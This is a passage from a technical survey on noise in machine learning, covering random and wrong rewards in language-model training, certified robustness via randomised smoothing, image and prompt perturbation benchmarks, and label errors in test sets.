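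Contamination may not fully explain the effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied these rewards on data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, and linked their effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. With clipping, the effects of random rewards need not cancel exactly, and the updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. This could bring out abilities the model already has, but the rewards give no information about which answers are right.

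*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen2.5 models for the layers involved in recalling memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion assumes much of what the study is meant to explain, so the overlap tests and the new arithmetic problems are better evidence for memorisation.

### Wrong reference answers

A checker that works perfectly still gives bad rewards if the reference answer is wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer inactive if the model never gives it and active if the model sometimes does. When it is inactive, every answer the model gives earns zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. When it is active, training rewards the model for repeating the mistake.

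The table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base scored after training on 800 mathematics questions with inactive noise and different shares of wrong reference answers. It gives average scores for six mathematics tests and for three tests of other knowledge and reasoning. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the others.

| Wrong references | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, with relabelling | Other tests, GRPO | Other tests, with relabelling |
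|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 58.0% | 60.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 57.2% | 61.0% |

Ordinary training improved the model considerably even when half the reference answers were wrong. The relabelling method did better by using the same early learning seen in image classifiers. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate on both mislabelled and correctly labelled questions. The method therefore replaces a reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and has remained the most common over time.

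Across noise levels from 10% to 90%, relabelling raised the average mathematics score by 3.9 points with active noise and 3.6 points with inactive noise. The supporting proof assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference answer. When this assumption is false, relabelling can reinforce mistakes, as it can in image classification.

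## Noise in test inputs and errors in test labels

Noise can also enter after training. Input noise can make a good model give wrong answers, while a wrong test label makes a right answer count as a mistake.

### Random noise and the nearest mistake

A linear classifier's decision boundary is where its score $w\cdot x+b$ is zero, and an input lies at a distance of

$$d=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

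from it. Suppose every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer, and that part is a single Gaussian number with the same standard deviation. The noise therefore flips the answer with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $z$. At a distance of 1 with $\sigma=0.5$, this is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%.

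A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose these run from 0 to 1 and the image lies at distance 1 from a flat decision boundary. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ in each value then has a total length of about 194 but leaves the classifier's answer unchanged 97.7% of the time. A change slightly longer than 1, aimed straight at the boundary, always flips the answer.

The formula also gives the distance to the boundary from the error rate. If noise with $\sigma=0.5$ flips a linear classifier's answer 2.3% of the time, the boundary is at a distance of 1, and no shorter change can alter the answer. A deep network's boundary is curved, so its error rate under noise does not determine the distance to the nearest mistake. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case changes to the training examples, makes networks more robust. But the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points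 out that adversarial training gives no guarantee, because researchers can only test the trained network against attacks they know.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to use the backwards calculation with any classifier. They turn a base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which gives the most common answer of $f$ on noisy copies of the input:

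$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\epsilon)=c\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer of $g$ then stays the same for every change to $x$ shorter than the certified radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)$, or about 0.64.

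The proof for two answers looks for the worst possible base classifier. Suppose someone changes the input by $\delta$. Among all base classifiers that give answer A with probability $p_A$ around the original input, the one that loses the most votes for A is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. It still gives answer A with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

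which is above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves answer A with at least 61% of the votes. The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture or training, and nobody can prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

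1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and calculate a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If this limit is above one half, return A with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the limit for $p_A$. Otherwise, decline to answer.

Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

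### What a certificate covers and costs

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. It guarantees that the answer will not change, but the answer may already be wrong. The certificate still holds under distribution shift because the proof concerns one input at a time, but the shift can make more of the certified answers wrong.

The certified changes are also small. A change of length 1 could alter a single pixel value by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Nobody would notice if every value in a 224 by 224 colour image were one step lighter, but that is a change of length 1.5, so a certificate with a radius of 1 does not cover it.

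Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that rate, 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, as *RRISE* (2026) notes. Without a certificate, the smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds per image using 100 noisy copies, but it gave no answer for 12% of images.

To reduce computation, *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes and then calibrates its radii on held-out data. This calibration assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data, an assumption that ordinary smoothing does not make. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also offers certificates that require less computation, but their guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each input separately.

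Smoothing also lowers accuracy. A network trained only on clean images has to classify noisy copies that may be unlike anything in its training data. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 comparison, using a different kind of noise, in which one method certified 10.6% of images after ordinary training, close to the 10% that guessing would get right, and 55.7% after training with noise.

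Newer methods first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the percentage of test images that a smoothed classifier gets right with at least the stated radius. The fixed-noise figures come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), and the last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

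| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoising, $\sigma=0.5$ for all images | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% | not reported |
| Denoising, $\sigma=1$ for all images | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% | not reported |
| Sun and colleagues, $\sigma$ chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

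More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at small ones. Sun and colleagues train a second smoothed classifier to pick the noise level for each image. This method certified some images at every radius in the table, but at each radius the better of the two fixed noise levels certified more.

Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoiser causes a covariate shift of its own. It misjudges some of the noise, so the cleaned images differ from the ones the classifier trained on. They therefore trained the classifier further on noise chosen to produce especially harmful denoising errors. This gave 74% at radius 0.5, while training on random noise, as earlier work had done, gave 68%. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, for which Hoeffding's margin is 13.6 points, so this improvement may be due to chance, though the improvement since 2019 is too large for that.

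Another approach gives certificates without random sampling. If no layer of a network can increase the distance between two inputs, a small change to the image can move the output only slightly, and the lead of the top class determines a radius within which the prediction cannot change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) built such a network with 2 billion weights and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, so this stronger guarantee still comes with much lower accuracy.

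### Blurred, flipped and distorted images

Most everyday damage to images is far larger than these certificates cover, so researchers measure its effects by experiment. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It used 42 kinds of damage at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as flipping the image, for 133 settings in total. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning and specialist knowledge.

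The strength of the image distortion poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Averaged over nine of the models, strong darkening lowered accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which makes an image look as if seen through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. Strong upsampling, which rescales the image and fills in the missing pixels, and strong elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the image, lowered accuracy the most. The largest drop for any model was 34 points.

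| Change to the image | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Colour removed | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Left and right swapped | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Turned upside down by a vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Removing the image altogether lowered scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Distorting the image therefore had less room to lower scores on MMMU-Pro, and the smaller losses there do not show that the models perceived the images better. On MMBench, strong upsampling removed about two thirds of what the image had contributed.

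Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how most of these models divide an image into small square patches. Darkening preserves the arrangement of pixels within each patch, while blur and distortion disturb it. They did not test this explanation. The comparison also depends on which settings they called mild and strong for each kind of damage, and mild glass blur sometimes did more harm than stronger glass blur. Some changes may not be pure input noise, because swapping left and right can change the correct answer to a question about position.

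Most mild damage did little or no harm. On MMBench, between 64% and 90% of the mild settings lowered a model's score by no more than one point. An average over all settings would therefore hide the few that cause larger drops, which is a problem if one of them is a routine resizing step in the software that prepares the images.

### What average accuracy hides

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Let $h$ be the share of images that a model gets right when clean and wrong when damaged, and $r$ the share for which the reverse happens. The drop in accuracy is

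$$h-r.$$

A 2-point drop in accuracy could mean that 2% of answers changed from right to wrong, or that 12% changed from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. The model is much less predictable in the second case, although its average accuracy is the same.

Confidence adds a further complication, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, illustrate with two images. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 80%. On the clean images, the model is right with 90% confidence on one and 60% on the other. After damage, it is right with 60% confidence on one and wrong with 80% confidence on the other. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but what happened depends on which result belongs to which image:

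- If the 90% image is now the one at 60%, the system has lost a correct answer that it used to accept. The other image has gone from a rejected correct answer to an accepted wrong one.
- If the 90% image is now the wrong one, an answer that the system rightly accepted has become an error that it also accepts. Nothing has changed for the other image.

Keeping the results for each image can also make later tests more efficient. Wei and colleagues artificially damaged images that 44 classifiers had got right, and ranked the images by the average probability each classifier still gave the correct class. They then tested the classifiers on photographs of the same images shown on a screen or printed on paper. In the mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on paper. Choosing 20% by confidence on the clean image captured 58% and 36%, and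 choosing at random would capture about 20%.

### Typing errors and changes of wording

Language models receive noisy inputs whenever people make typing errors or phrase the same question differently. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on widely used benchmarks by altering questions in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. In a sample checked by a language model, 99.8% of the questions kept all the information they needed. People also checked the riskiest kinds of change.

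Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 if it does not. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big],$$

where $D$ is the question and $P$ is its wording. The first part is large if some questions are consistently harder than others. The second is large if the same question is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For example, suppose a model always answers one question correctly and gets another right in half of its versions. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125 from the wording. Wording therefore accounts for two thirds.

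Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares do not measure how much accuracy a model loses. If a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and the other two right half the time, wording accounts for just over half of the variance, although average accuracy is 99%. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so any randomness in the model's answers counts as an effect of wording.

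The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the question, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
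|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing and spacing errors harmed every model, while padding harmed the small Llama model much more than the commercial ones. Paraphrases were mostly harmless, perhaps because another language model wrote them in more conventional language. Combining two changes was usually worse than either alone, and some pairs lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 45%. Since each figure in the table is the worst of several results, chance makes the losses look somewhat larger than they are.

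Newer versions have since replaced both commercial models, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current systems. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, but the loss caused by the most harmful typing and spacing errors fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-5.4, by contrast, lost only 3% of its accuracy on Golikov and colleagues' rewritten mathematics problems, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the model and the task.

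A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The smallest possible alteration, two neighbours swapping places, gives a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of about 0.9 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Quotation marks and line breaks gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.67, meaning that several models changed rank. A small lead on one version of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

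Noise can also enter partway through an answer, for instance when one model continues another's work. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish. A wrong calculation in those steps reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60% and that of large models by much less. Irrelevant extra steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6%.

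### Wrong answers in the answer key

Test scores measure agreement with the labels, whether or not the labels are right. Suppose a test has two classes, a random fraction $q$ of the labels is wrong, and a model's true accuracy is $A$. The model scores a point if it is right and the label is right, or if both are wrong, so its expected score is

$$A(1-q)+(1-A)q=q+(1-2q)A.$$

With 5% of labels wrong, a model that is 95% accurate scores 90.5%, and a perfect model scores 95%. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but does not remove this gap between accuracy and score. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but it bounds how far the first model's measured score is from 90.5% instead of from 95%.

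Random label errors don't change how models rank on average, but they make good models harder to tell apart. If 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are flipped at random, a model that is wrong 2% of the time has a measured error rate of 6.8%, and a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a measured error rate of 5.9%. The second model makes half as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is only 13% lower.

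Test-label errors that follow a pattern can make a worse model score higher than a better one. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, and all of those are faint cases of pneumonia recorded as healthy, a model that diagnoses every patient correctly scores 95%, while one that learned the same mistakes from its training labels can score 100%.

Well-known benchmarks contain enough errors to matter. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic language models, cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten standard test sets. It also cites a 2025 estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and that allowing for them can change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. If all of those errors were wrong answers in the key, a model that answered every MMLU question correctly would score about 93.5%.

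Correcting errors has changed rankings on other tests too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an audit of tests in which models turn questions into database queries. In that audit, correcting the questions and reference queries could change the order of methods. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing suspect tasks changed leaderboards for software and data-analysis agents, including that of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test.

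Label errors also spread, because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for these errors by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty from many models' answers. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others.

Sometimes a test example has no clear right answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. One language model judged 191 of 450 suspicious pairs to be errors, but at least two of the three judge models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. Removing the 191 pairs, about 2% of the test, raised one model's score from 68.45% to 69.19%. Repairing the training data instead raised the score on the original test by 0.51 points, so cleaning the test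 changed the score slightly more than the training improvement the test was meant to measure.

The way auditors choose questions to check can also bias the corrected scores. For *Jais 3*, auditors reviewed every question that at least one of several strong models got wrong. This finds errors efficiently but misses any question where all the models agree with a wrong label. Removing only the errors that lowered models' scores tends to raise those scores too far. Checking a random sample of all the questions takes more work for each error found but gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate.
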